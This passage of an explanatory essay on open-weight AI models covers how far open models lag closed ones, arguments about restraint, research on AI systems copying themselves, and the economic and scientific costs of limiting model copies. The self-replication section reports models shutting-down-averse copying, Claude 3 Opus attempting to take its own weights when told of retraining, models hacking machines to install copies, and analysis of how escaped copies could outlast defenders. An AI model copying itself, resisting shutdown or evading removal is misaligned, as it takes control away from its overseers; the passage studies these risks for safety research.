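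In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3's lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. Epoch AI used a different measure from AISI's, so this figure doesn't show that the gap widened after AISI's tests.

All these figures measure the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open model about as good, not the difference in ability on a given day. The closed models released in the meantime may be much better, and the American government's testing centre, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 still significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. It also warns that private tests may exaggerate the lag, since testers often use open models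 through outside companies that may run them poorly.

Release dates also don't account for models that a developer keeps to itself. If a company uses a model internally for six months before selling it, rivals are further behind than the published lag suggests. The figures don't record how the followers caught up, so we can't use them to work out how long the lag would have been if the leaders had released nothing to imitate. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps in cyber ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

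### "Someone else will build it anyway"

Opponents of restraint often argue that it can't prevent a dangerous model from being built, only change who builds it. The strongest version of this argument is that restraint makes matters worse, because the developers most worried about the dangers are the most willing to hold back, and if they stop, developers who worry less and test less will take the lead. Even Barnett accepts that a country that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals. Amodei mainly fears that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than the United States, whether or not they publish them.

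The argument that caution lets less careful rivals take the lead is much stronger against halting training than against keeping weights private. A developer that refuses to train a more powerful model may lose its lead. If it trains the model but doesn't publish the weights, it can still use and sell the model, and less careful rivals gain no advantage. It may even stay further ahead, because rivals can't start from its weights. Someone who wants to publish the weights would have to argue instead that keeping them private achieves little, because an equivalent will soon be public.

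A delay of a few months can still be valuable. AISI describes the lag of open models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. This works only if the repairs reach users in time. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users.

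The length of the delay depends on the closest rival that won't limit its own model. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 came out on the same day in February 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro followed two weeks later, and all three score within two points of one another on Epoch AI's index. If one of these companies had refused to sell its model, customers would have had an equivalent almost at once. If all three had refused, it would have mattered far more, because every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months (range four to 14). For the first few months, then, only a handful of companies under one government can supply an equivalent, but a much larger group can do so later.

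Restraint might also slow the followers. If the leaders release nothing, rivals have no answers to collect and less evidence about which methods work. Suppose, as an invented example, that open developers normally catch up in four months but would need seven without a model to imitate. If all the leaders refused to release, the open equivalent would arrive three months later than usual. The effect is probably largest for a new kind of model, as o1 was. When everyone already expects a larger model to be better, another demonstration adds little evidence.

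A developer would fear losing its lead less if rivals held back too. Amodei thinks limited cooperation with China against AI-assisted biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's own interest. Each side would still want proof that the other was complying, and Barnett argues that almost any lasting restraint requires international verification. Verification gets harder every year as training takes fewer chips. If a training run needs 100,000 chips today and that number falls sixfold each year, inspectors will have to look for clusters of about 2,800 chips after two years. Barnett concludes that governments wanting to restrain AI progress for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some AI research as well as large training runs.

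## AI systems that copy themselves

A person or company decided to make each of the copies described so far. An AI system that could copy itself might make more without anyone deciding that it should. Researchers have tested parts of this ability since 2023, and by 2026 some open-weight models could install working copies of themselves on other computers in laboratory tests.

### What autonomous replication requires

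In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) count a copy as self-replication only if it has the same functions as the original and runs separately, so that it keeps working if someone shuts down the original. By this definition, an agent has not replicated itself if it installs its own software on a second computer but still sends every question to a hosted model, because the original and the copy would both stop if the developer switched off that model.

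Autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) is a broader idea, which METR proposed in 2023. Pan and colleagues list the steps METR described:

1. Get hold of money, whether by freelancing or by committing crimes online.
2. Spend it, or trade on anything else it controls, to gain more computing power.
3. Install its own weights and the software around them on new machines, and improve itself.
4. Recognise when a strategy has failed and try another.

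Self-replication in the narrow sense is only part of the third step. A system that can install a copy of itself on a machine somebody lends it may still be unable to pay for another machine or find a replacement when a cloud company closes its account.

If an AI system could do all of this, its developer would no longer control the number of copies. The agents that broke into Hugging Face still ran on machines OpenAI controlled, so OpenAI could stop them once it understood what they were doing. Copies that carried their own weights to rented or hijacked computers would have many different hosts, and any copy that people missed could start copying itself again. Barnett cites a RAND study of extreme countermeasures, such as shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. He warns that even these might fail, partly because some data centres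 are shielded against such pulses.

### Tests on machines the researchers supplied

The first widely discussed tests came from Fudan University in Shanghai and were reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024). The researchers told two open-weight models to replicate themselves on a prepared computer, and each model made ten attempts without human help. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded nine times and Meta's Llama 3.1-70B five times. Neither model ever refused. Some failures came from basic mistakes. Llama sometimes overlooked that a working copy needs a running model, and in one failed trial an AI system shut down the model it was running on.

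In March 2025 the same group tested 32 models, again ten times each. Each AI system had to log in to a separate virtual machine with credentials the researchers supplied, move its files there, install missing software and start the copy. Eleven of the 32 succeeded at least once, although the paper's discussion section gives the number as nine.

Pan and colleagues write that the success rate for self-copying rose from 10% to 70% as models grew from 14 billion to 123 billion weights. Size explains only part of this, since another model with 14 billion weights succeeded in 30% of its trials and one with 32 billion succeeded in 70%, as often as the largest. Success rates also correlated fairly well (0.69) with models' scores on a broad set of tests of general ability. With only ten trials per model, these rates are rough estimates. Seven successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere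 from about 35% to 93%.

The researchers acknowledge that they assigned the task by hand and provided the computing power. The experiments therefore tested only whether the models could install a copy, not whether they could have earned money or found a machine.

RepliBench, which AISI published in 2025, covers more of the process but splits it into separate tasks. Its 20 groups of tasks include passing the identity checks of financial services and buying computing power from a cloud company. AISI reports that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the groups, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. The models did best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on the new machines and keep their access.

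A model can score well on separate tasks and still be unlikely to complete the whole process. If a model had a 60% chance at each of four stages, and the stages were independent, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. Some RepliBench results also count a task as passed if any of ten attempts succeeds. By this measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more than half the time on 15 of the 20 task groups, but a model with only a 7% chance of success per attempt would pass about half the time. AISI cautions that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model could replicate in the real world or that it would try to.

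Another benchmark, *SOCK* (2025), tested eight models, which succeeded in 26 of 40 combinations of model and task, or 65%. Efficiency mattered more to the results than raw capability.

### Results from 2026

Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested whether models could also gain access to a machine without permission, a step the Fudan tests had left out. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) set up deliberately vulnerable computers and told each model to break into one and install a working copy there. The open-weight models copied themselves. Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead.

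| Model | What it installed | Successes when it did not refuse | Successes in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | A Qwen model | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | A Qwen model | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | A Qwen model | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | A Qwen model | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | A Qwen model | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion weights | Itself | 19% | 7% |
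| Qwen3.6, 27 billion weights | Itself | 33% | 27% |

Air and colleagues emphasise the rates that exclude refusals, because people can remove refusals from an open-weight model. That is reasonable for the Qwen models. For the closed models, the rate over all runs is closer to what an ordinary customer would get. The 81% measures skill at installing someone else's model. To copy itself, Opus 4.6 would first have to get its own weights out of Anthropic's protected systems.

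The copies could also make further copies. In one demonstration, the smaller Qwen3.6 model started from a single instruction in Canada and spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help, before the researchers stopped it. But in separate tests with the larger Qwen3.5, the success rate without refusals was 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third. At those rates, the chance of completing all three steps with a single try at each is about 1 in 1,000. The targets differed, so the decline doesn't prove that copies get worse with each generation.

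Anthropic published its own study in October 2026. According to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process in tests the researchers had simplified by removing some security steps, but models with fewer than 30 billion weights struggled to finish. Palisade's 27-billion-weight model had finished a third of the runs it didn't refuse, so the size a model needs depends on the test.

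Anthropic's researchers also ran a small model across 15 cheap Android TV boxes. They think small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves onto such devices, which would give the models far more places to run than data centres do. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) summarises the critics' reply that the experiments were simplified, that the controlling model ran elsewhere, and that the results don't demonstrate self-replication. If the copies depended on that controlling model, they would also fail the Fudan group's requirement that a copy be separate.

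### Prepared targets and defended ones

Critics of these tests mainly object that copying files in a prepared environment is very different from surviving when people are trying to stop it. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive computer security, said that Palisade's test environments were "like soft jelly" and that the results might look far less scary in a company with even moderate monitoring. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes him from The Guardian. He added that malware has copied itself for decades. A language model is much easier to notice, because it has to send about 100 gigabytes over the network each time it takes over a new machine.

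Air and colleagues concede much of this. Each of their targets had one flaw that was easy to exploit, none of the usual defences, and login details in a place where real systems rarely keep them. They also told the model which machine to attack. Outside the laboratory, the model would have to find computers that it could reach over the internet, with powerful enough chips and a flaw it could exploit. The researchers think this search is probably the main bottleneck, but they did not test it.

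They are less convinced that defenders would notice in time. Large data transfers and heavy chip use are routine at companies that work with AI, and the copies varied in how they moved and set up their files. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of ten days to detect an intruder, according to a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant. But that median comes from ordinary intrusions, which may involve far less data, so it is weak evidence about how long a copied model could stay hidden. No test has yet put a replicating model against defenders trying to remove it.

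### Whether a model would try

A person could order a model to copy itself, much as criminals release computer worms today. The model would need the ability to do this but no inclination of its own. This is the simpler danger with open-weight models, whose refusals are easy to remove.

Most of the evidence that models would copy themselves without being asked comes from situations designed to provoke it. In one trial, Pan and colleagues gave a model a file stating that an upgrade would permanently shut it down, and asked it to keep the system running through the upgrade. The model copied itself to another machine. Nobody had mentioned copying, though the request to keep the system running came close to suggesting it. Air and colleagues cite a stronger experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and others, who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents stating that its developer would retrain it to comply with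 harmful requests. Given the chance, the model tried to take its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition.

According to Air and colleagues, AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-copying in its evaluations. They expect models to become more inclined to copy themselves as companies train them to pursue long tasks independently, since a system that gets shut down can't finish its task. This prediction is theoretical, and experiments so far neither confirm nor refute it.

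### When copies would spread

Even a model that can replicate and tries to will spread only if each copy makes more than one successor, on average, before somebody shuts it down. Let a be the number of attempts a copy makes in its lifetime and s the chance that an attempt succeeds. The average number of successors is

R = a × s

If every copy eventually gets shut down, a population that starts with N copies will have about N × Rᵍ after g generations. These examples start with 1,000 copies:

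| Attempts per copy | Chance of success | Successors per copy (R) | Copies after ten generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 0.75 | about 56 |
| 4 | 25% | 1 | about 1,000 |
| 3 | 50% | 1.5 | about 58,000 |

With three attempts, a 25% chance of success leaves the population dying out, while a 50% chance multiplies it by about 58. If R is close to 1, a modest improvement in the model or weakening of the defences can therefore determine whether the population dies out or grows.

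These are averages, and a population that starts with one copy can die out by bad luck even when R is above 1. If each copy makes three independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, let q be the chance that a copy's whole line eventually dies out. For that to happen, every attempt must either fail, with probability 0.5, or produce a successor whose own line dies out, with probability 0.5q. So q = (0.5 + 0.5q)³, which gives q ≈ 0.24, and a single escaped copy would fail to establish itself about a quarter of the time. With ten independent copies, the chance that all ten lines die out is less than one in a million, so stopping the first escape is much better than relying on later copies to fail.

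### How shutdown and computing cost change the result

Shutting copies down sooner gives them fewer attempts to copy themselves. If a copy takes an hour per attempt and succeeds a third of the time, as the smaller Qwen3.6 did, it must survive more than three hours to make more than one successor on average. At a 6% success rate, it would need about 17 hours.

If a copy survived for ten days, the median in Mandiant's report, and found a suitable machine every hour, it could make 240 attempts and produce about 14 successors even at a 6% success rate. If it took 100 hours to find and attack each machine, the copy would make only 2.4 attempts and, at a 33% success rate, produce an average of 0.8 successors. If defenders noticed each copy within a day, it would need a new target at least every eight hours to replace itself at that same 33% rate. The scarcity of suitable machines may protect people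 more than the difficulty of installing the copy, and small models that run on ordinary devices would weaken that protection.

Growth also slows as the copies use up the available machines or owners repair the flaws. With R at 1.5, the population stops growing once a third of the suitable machines are out of reach. But if people removed 98% of the copies once and changed nothing else, the population would recover in about ten generations.

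A copy that rents its computer instead of hijacking one has to earn enough to cover the rent. Air and colleagues put the rent at $1 to $2 an hour for the smaller Qwen models. At $1.50, a copy pays $36 a day. Suppose it earns $50 a day and has to pay a week's rent in advance for each successor. It saves $14 a day, so it needs 18 days to save the $252 advance. If cloud companies usually close such accounts within 18 days, the population dies out even when every installation works. Halving the rent would raise the daily saving to $32 and lower the advance to $126, so the copy could pay for a successor in about four days.

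The income in this example is invented, and earning it could be difficult. A copy doing honest work would compete with legal instances of the same model, whose operators don't have to hide. Crime might pay better but would give the police a reason to look for the copy. More capable models could earn more and break into better-defended machines, but they cost more to run. Running one copy of Kimi K3 on 32 H100s would cost over $1,500 a day at Hyperstack's price of $64 an hour.

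### Which copies would survive

If copies differ in ways that they pass on to their successors, the ones that are hardest to stop will make up a growing share of the population, even if none of them has the goal of surviving. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 copies have an R of 0.75, and the other ten have an R of 1.5 because they choose hosts that nobody watches closely. After ten generations, there would be about 56 copies of the first kind and 577 of the second. The second kind would have grown from 1% of the population to 91%.

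Shutdown efforts can strengthen the effect. Defenders find the conspicuous copies first, so the remaining copies are, on average, better hidden or more cautious. The overall success rate would rise over time even if no individual copy improved.

However, selection requires lasting differences between copies, and exact copies of a file have identical weights. The Palisade model also passed on its original instruction unchanged. Lasting differences would have to come from altered instructions, notes that a copy leaves for its successors, or further training, which takes more computing power than running the model. If a copy survives because it landed on a neglected server, its successors gain no advantage unless they also look for neglected servers. Selection might even favour copies that do little harm, since people have a strong reason to track down a copy that steals money or disrupts a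 hospital.

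## The economic cost of fewer copies

A developer pays to train a model once, however many copies it then runs. Limiting the copies spreads that cost over less use, so each answer becomes more expensive to provide. If the limit is instead on how many organizations can hold the model, a single holder can still run as many copies as it likes. The cost then comes from weaker competition and the holder's power to choose its customers.

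### How copies pay for training

If training costs F, running the model costs v per million tokens, and customers use n million tokens over the model's lifetime, the average cost per million tokens is

F ÷ n + v

A model might cost $1 billion to train and $2 per million tokens to run. If customers use 10¹⁵ tokens, training adds $1 per million tokens, and the average cost is $3. If a cap on copies holds use to a tenth of that, training adds $10 and the average rises to $12. These numbers are invented, but a cap that reduces use raises the average cost in the same way for any model with a high training cost and a low running cost.

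Under the cap, users get a tenth as many answers as they would without it, but spend 40% as much. A customer who values a million tokens at $5 would not buy them at $12, even though serving that customer would cost only $2. If too few customers would pay $12, the developer would have no commercial reason to train the model.

Competition can raise the average cost too. If five developers each spend $1 billion on similar models and split the 10¹⁵ tokens equally, training adds $5 per million tokens to the $2 running cost, for an average of $7. Open weights avoid this duplication, because five companies can run the same published model and compete on price. But this pushes the price towards the running cost, which leaves nothing to repay whoever trained the model. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half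 of its immediate costs to the developer. Developers who publish their weights must therefore expect to gain in the longer term.

### Why copies and training multiply each other

A hospital that trains a surgeon gets one surgeon, while a developer that trains a model can run thousands of copies. Epoch AI calls this property "train once, deploy many" and has built a simple model of its effect on output. T is the computing power a developer spends on training, and I is the computing power it spends on running the result. The model makes two assumptions:

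- Doubling I doubles output, because twice as many copies do twice the work.
- The developer can divide T by any number x and keep output the same by multiplying I by xᶜ. For example, a less thoroughly trained model can make up for it by producing several answers and keeping the best.

Setting x equal to T shrinks the training to a single unit and raises the running computation to I × Tᶜ. By the first assumption, output is proportional to running computation, so

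output = constant × I × Tᶜ

Doubling both I and T multiplies output by 2 × 2ᶜ. Epoch AI estimates that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty, and at that value output quadruples. If c were 0.5, output would still grow to about 2.8 times its original level.

A cap on copies holds I roughly constant. The developer can partly offset this by using its spare chips for training. In the table, c is 1, and the developer starts with one unit of computing power for training and one for running. Without a cap, it always splits its computing power equally between the two.

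| Total computing power | Output without a cap | Output with running capped at one unit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 1 | 1 |
| 4 units | 4 | 3 |
| 20 units | 100 | 19 |
| 200 units | 10,000 | 199 |

The cap reduces output by a quarter when computing power doubles, and by 98% when computing power grows a hundredfold. A cap that seems mild when a government or company sets it can therefore become severe as chips become more plentiful. A cap on the number of instances would reduce output less, since the developer could make each instance faster.

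The trade between training and running works only over a few orders of magnitude, because more training eventually stops improving performance on a given task and every piece of work needs some minimum of computation. Epoch AI shows that returns still increase if the trade works only while the ratio of T to I stays within certain bounds. In the last row of the table, the capped developer spends 199 times as much on training as on running. If extra training has stopped helping by then, the cap's economic cost is higher than the table shows.

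The formula also measures the amount of work, not its value. Epoch AI assumes stable prices, but a company that can suddenly get a thousand market reports will pay less for each. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) gives a preliminary estimate that the short-run price elasticity of demand for language models is just above one. A 10% price cut would then raise use by a little over 10%, and total spending would barely change. In the longer run, customers may respond more strongly as they build new products around cheaper models.

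### What users save with open weights

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) gives the most detailed estimate of these savings, using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests on to many models. In summer 2025, customers paid an average of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. The open models scored about 90% as high on a test of graduate-level science. Yet closed models handled about 80% of the tokens and took about 96% of the revenue.

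Nagle and Yue then estimated how much customers would save by switching to open models. For each closed model in each week, they looked for an open model that was cheaper and did better on a given test, and assumed that all the closed model's use moved to it. This would cut spending by about 70%. The same reduction across the whole 2025 market, which they estimated at $35.1 billion, would save $24.8 billion.

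Nagle and Yue separately estimated what a ban on open weights would cost, assuming that open models vanish and their users switch to the cheapest closed model that is at least as good. Users would pay $350 million to $1.23 billion more per year, or 1.0% to 3.5% of total spending. This is less than the savings figure above because customers weren't making most of those savings. Few people used open models at the time, and some closed models were also cheap.

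The smaller figure is probably too low, mainly because it leaves out the effect of open models on the prices of closed ones. If closed developers had no open rivals and raised their prices by 10%, for example, customers who bought the same amount would pay about $3.4 billion more. There is some evidence that open models hold prices down. On OpenRouter, sixteen companies offered the open model DeepSeek-V3 and competed on price, while all five outlets for the closed model Claude Sonnet 4 charged the same. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that closed developers cut their prices after each major open release. Nagle and Yue also leave out models that people run on their own machines or train further for their own purposes. But OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the market, and its customers may not be typical.

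The loss from a ban would probably be larger now, because customers have moved towards open models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 62% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2026 and 23% in July. The rest went to open models and to other companies' closed ones. In a later version of the paper on elasticity, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis found that open models cost about 90% less than comparable closed ones.

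Near the frontier, the savings are smaller. Taboga compares what it cost to run a standard set of tests on each model:

| Model | Weights | Cost of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $5,631 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $640 |

Kimi K3 cost 29% less than GPT-5.6 Sol, but nearly four times as much as Grok 4.5, a somewhat weaker closed model. Part of the gap in average prices between open and closed models therefore reflects the models' capability and size.

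The wider benefits of open weights, such as new products that build on them, are harder to measure. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says studies of their economic effect are limited, and instead uses an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national incomes in the long run. The comparison is loose, because the largest open models need expensive chips, while most open-source software runs on a laptop.

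### Prices and waiting for restricted models

Restricted models show more directly what limits cost the people who want access. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing security flaws. It charged them $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits, according to Quartz (2026), so some participants paid much less.

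Fable 5, a model of the same class with more safeguards, went on general sale in June at $10 and $50. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* later listed lower prices for restricted access, from $8 and $40 for vetted security teams and life scientists. Restricted models are therefore not always expensive, and for many organisations the wait matters more than the price.

The general public waited nine weeks between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5. The wait probably cost little for a company that wanted help with ordinary programming, since it could use the previous model. Banks had more to lose. iAfrica's *Banks Brace for Wave of AI-Powered Cyberattacks* reported that several American banks had access to Mythos that spring, but no bank in Australia, the United Kingdom or Europe did. AISI found that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in computer security,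 so a bank that waits three months loses roughly half of its time to prepare before open models catch up.

Some of the protection reached the excluded banks anyway. Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation were among the participants. When they fix a flaw in widely used software, everyone who installs the update benefits, but they can't fix the private code a bank wrote for itself.

### Small firms and countries outside the approved group

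Large companies already use AI more than small ones. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on American census data, reports that 18% of firms used AI in at least one part of their business between November 2025 and January 2026. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the share was 50% to 60%.

Vetting can widen this gap, because much of the work is the same for a small customer as for a large one. If an application costs $50,000 in staff time and legal advice, it adds 1% to the AI costs of a firm that spends $5 million and doubles those of a firm that spends $50,000. The website My Big Plunge reports in *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Sparks Cybersecurity Scramble Across U.S. Banks* that smaller American banks faced barriers of cost and access, and that larger banks were sharing their findings with them. This helps with flaws the banks have in common,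 but the smaller banks still depend on what their competitors choose to share.

Publishing a model's weights doesn't solve the problem for most small firms either, since few have the chips or staff to run a large model. These firms benefit mainly when hosting companies compete to run it for them.

Countries face a similar divide. *Banking sector buckles up to tackle rising cybersecurity risks from Mythos* (Das and Panda, 2026) reported that Mythos Preview went to selected enterprises in the United States while India's finance minister was warning that her country's banks might not withstand the attacks such models make possible. Anthropic later extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The expansion still leaves out most countries, and Anthropic decides which ones to add.

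### What a few holders gain

Fewer holders give a thief fewer places to attack. If each holder has a 2% annual risk of theft, the invented figure from earlier, at least one of a thousand independent holders would almost certainly lose a copy within a year. With five holders, the risk of a theft would be about 10%, and with one it would be 2%. Most of the security benefit therefore comes from going from a thousand holders to five. Going from five to one adds much less and removes all competition to supply that model.

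Having five holders doesn't guarantee competition, however. The five outlets for Claude Sonnet 4 charged identical prices, which Nagle and Yue take as a sign that Anthropic set them. For approved holders to compete on price, they would have to be free to set their own prices. A short list of customers doesn't guarantee security either. Raj Abrol writes in *Why Mythos could destroy Britain’s banking industry* that a group on a private Discord channel reportedly reached Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors on the day the company announced the model. The group apparently gained use of the model but not its weights.

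The market for running language models has become less concentrated. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage market share and adding the results, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* finds that this index fell from 4,558 to 2,086, which is roughly a change from two equal-sized companies to five. It concludes that the market is correcting itself and that regulators have less reason to intervene. But open models provided part of that competition, so the finding is poor evidence about a market in which rules let only a few organisations hold model weights.

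*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) examines the extreme case of a country that buys all its AI from one foreign supplier. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a firm pays workers $30 an hour for work that a model can do at a running cost of $3. When firms adopt the model, the workers crowd into other jobs, where they earn $20. The supplier can then charge almost $20 before firms would rather hire people again. Most of the gain goes abroad as profit, and the firm's customers see only a small price cut. If several suppliers competed, the price would fall towards $3. The workers would still earn $20, but the things they buy would be cheaper.

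Workers displaced by AI can lose their jobs and still face expensive goods if a monopoly AI supplier keeps its prices high. Regulating those prices is difficult because the supplier can charge both for access and for each use, so if a government caps one fee, the supplier can raise the other. Athey and Scott Morton find that regulating both fees, along with policies that create productive work for displaced people, can leave the country better off. Their result is theoretical and assumes a monopoly, while today's market has several suppliers. A rule that left only one holder of the best model would bring the market closer to that assumption.

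Requiring developers to be more open may not help. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) models a developer that responds to such a requirement by changing its licence fee, which under some conditions leaves society worse off.

### Dependence and political power

Customers of a closed model can lose it overnight. The export-control order of 12 June 2026 covered only foreign nationals, but it led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. Anthropic said it couldn't identify foreign nationals quickly enough to block only them (TechTarget, *Anthropic models' foreign national ban exposes AI dependency risks*). Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few companies relied on it. The same order a year after release could have done far more damage, especially since most firms concentrate their use on a single model, as Demirer and colleagues (2025) found.

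A company can protect itself by testing a second model in advance and designing its software to make switching possible. This costs money, and it works only if another supplier has a good enough model. The July letter on Microsoft's website also raises the concern that customers tied to one provider could lose the knowledge they build up over time. With open weights, a customer can move the same model to another host or its own machines.

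The order also gave the American government a say in which organisations could defend themselves with the model. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco and Dragos, two American companies, kept their access to the earlier preview, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access. Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American firms again, the South China Morning Post reported. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that companies may have to check whether foreign staff can reach a controlled model through other software that uses it.

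Rival models limited this power, because customers could switch to them. If one organisation held the only copy of a much more capable model, whoever controlled it could decide which companies and countries benefited. A government might withhold access during a trade dispute. The company holding the model might gain power over its own government if the army or the tax office couldn't work without it. Limiting copies to reduce the risk of misuse by outsiders therefore makes misuse by the holder more serious.

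Other countries have a reason to avoid depending on foreign AI. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) predicts that the shutdown will strengthen the European Union's case for "AI sovereignty". A proposed EU law is meant to keep access to strategically important AI from depending on the discretion of foreign states. If several countries train their own models as a result, each will pay the training cost again, and more parties will hold such models.

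### Hosted access and delay as cheaper limits

Supporters of limits reply that people can get most of the benefit without having the weights. A developer that hosts its model can run millions of copies and spread the training cost over all of them, so the average-cost argument applies to a cap on copies but not to keeping the weights private. Taboga argues that most customers want a working service, which also needs chips, software tools, up-to-date information and someone to hold responsible for failures. Even Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions within days of announcing Kimi K3 because it lacked the capacity to serve everyone.

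The growth of closed models supports this reply. Their weekly use on OpenRouter rose almost fortyfold between January 2025 and July 2026, even as their share fell. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, finds that closed models tend to attract high-value tasks, while open models handle large volumes of cheaper work. But OpenRouter's customers also use open models as a hosted service, so they get the convenience of hosting and benefit from competition between hosts. There is no such competition when only the developer hosts a model.

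Structured access and staged release are compromises between publishing a model's weights and banning their release. The American government agency NTIA includes both among the policy options in *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The agency notes that broad restrictions could slow research and drive investment and talent to countries with looser rules, and that narrower restrictions may impose lower costs.

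A delay costs less than a ban because users eventually get the model. Suppose a model's published weights would be worth $100 million a month to users for 18 months, until something better replaced them. A ban would cost $1.8 billion, while a three-month delay would cost $300 million, or 17% as much. But a model is usually worth most when it is new. If its monthly value fell steadily from $100 million to zero over the same 18 months, a ban would cost $900 million and a three-month delay would cost $275 million, or 31% as much.

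Hosted access during the delay would reduce the loss further, but the developer would have to commit to a release date or to clear conditions for release. Without that commitment, a delay could last until the model was obsolete, and users would lose as much as under a ban.

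## The scientific cost of fewer copies

A hosted model gives most customers what they need, but a scientist may need to run the same model again years later or examine its internals. If the developer holds the only copies, outsiders can do either only as long as the developer allows it. Training a model only once also limits research, because nobody can then tell which of its traits come from the training method and which from chance, however many people have the weights.

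### When a model disappears

On a Monday in March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would shut down Codex, a model that writes computer code, by that Thursday. Researchers had used Codex in about a hundred papers, according to AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*. They couldn't download the model, and OpenAI advised them to switch to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Researchers couldn't use the replacement to check old results, even though The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* suggested it was probably better at programming. If it gave a different answer, they couldn't tell whether the original paper was wrong or the two models differed.

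After criticism, OpenAI offered researchers continued access to Codex. They had to apply for OpenAI's approval, and the offer lasted for a "limited period of time" that OpenAI didn't specify. OpenAI evidently still had the weights, so it could have let people repeat the experiments for as long as it liked.

Developers now tend to give more warning before retiring a model. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice in *Model deprecations*, its list of retired models. That is enough time to finish a study, but not to check one after publication. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2026, a year after releasing it.

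In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) measured how often this affects medical research. They searched 61,077 paper abstracts for language models applied to biomedical tasks and found 8,931 uses of the 50 most common models in 5,242 papers. Commercial closed models accounted for 78% of the uses. In 42% of cases, the developer had already retired the model when the paper came out or planned to retire it within two years. A third of the papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5 appeared after Anthropic had retired it. Almost 2,500 papers used GPT-4, the most common model, which OpenAI had scheduled to shut down on 23 October 2026.

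The 42% is the share of experiments that people will soon be unable to repeat exactly, not the share of findings that are wrong or lost. If a paper claims that language models in general can summarise patient records, for example, testing a newer model may be more informative than repeating the experiment exactly. Exact repetition matters most when somebody suspects an error or fraud, or wants to measure how models have changed.

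Repeating a study also requires more than keeping the model available. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, tried to repeat 18 studies that had used OpenAI's models and published their code and data. For 13 of them, the published material was incomplete or wouldn't run, which would have been a problem even if OpenAI had kept every model running. The researchers partly reproduced two of the other five studies and could not reproduce the remaining three.

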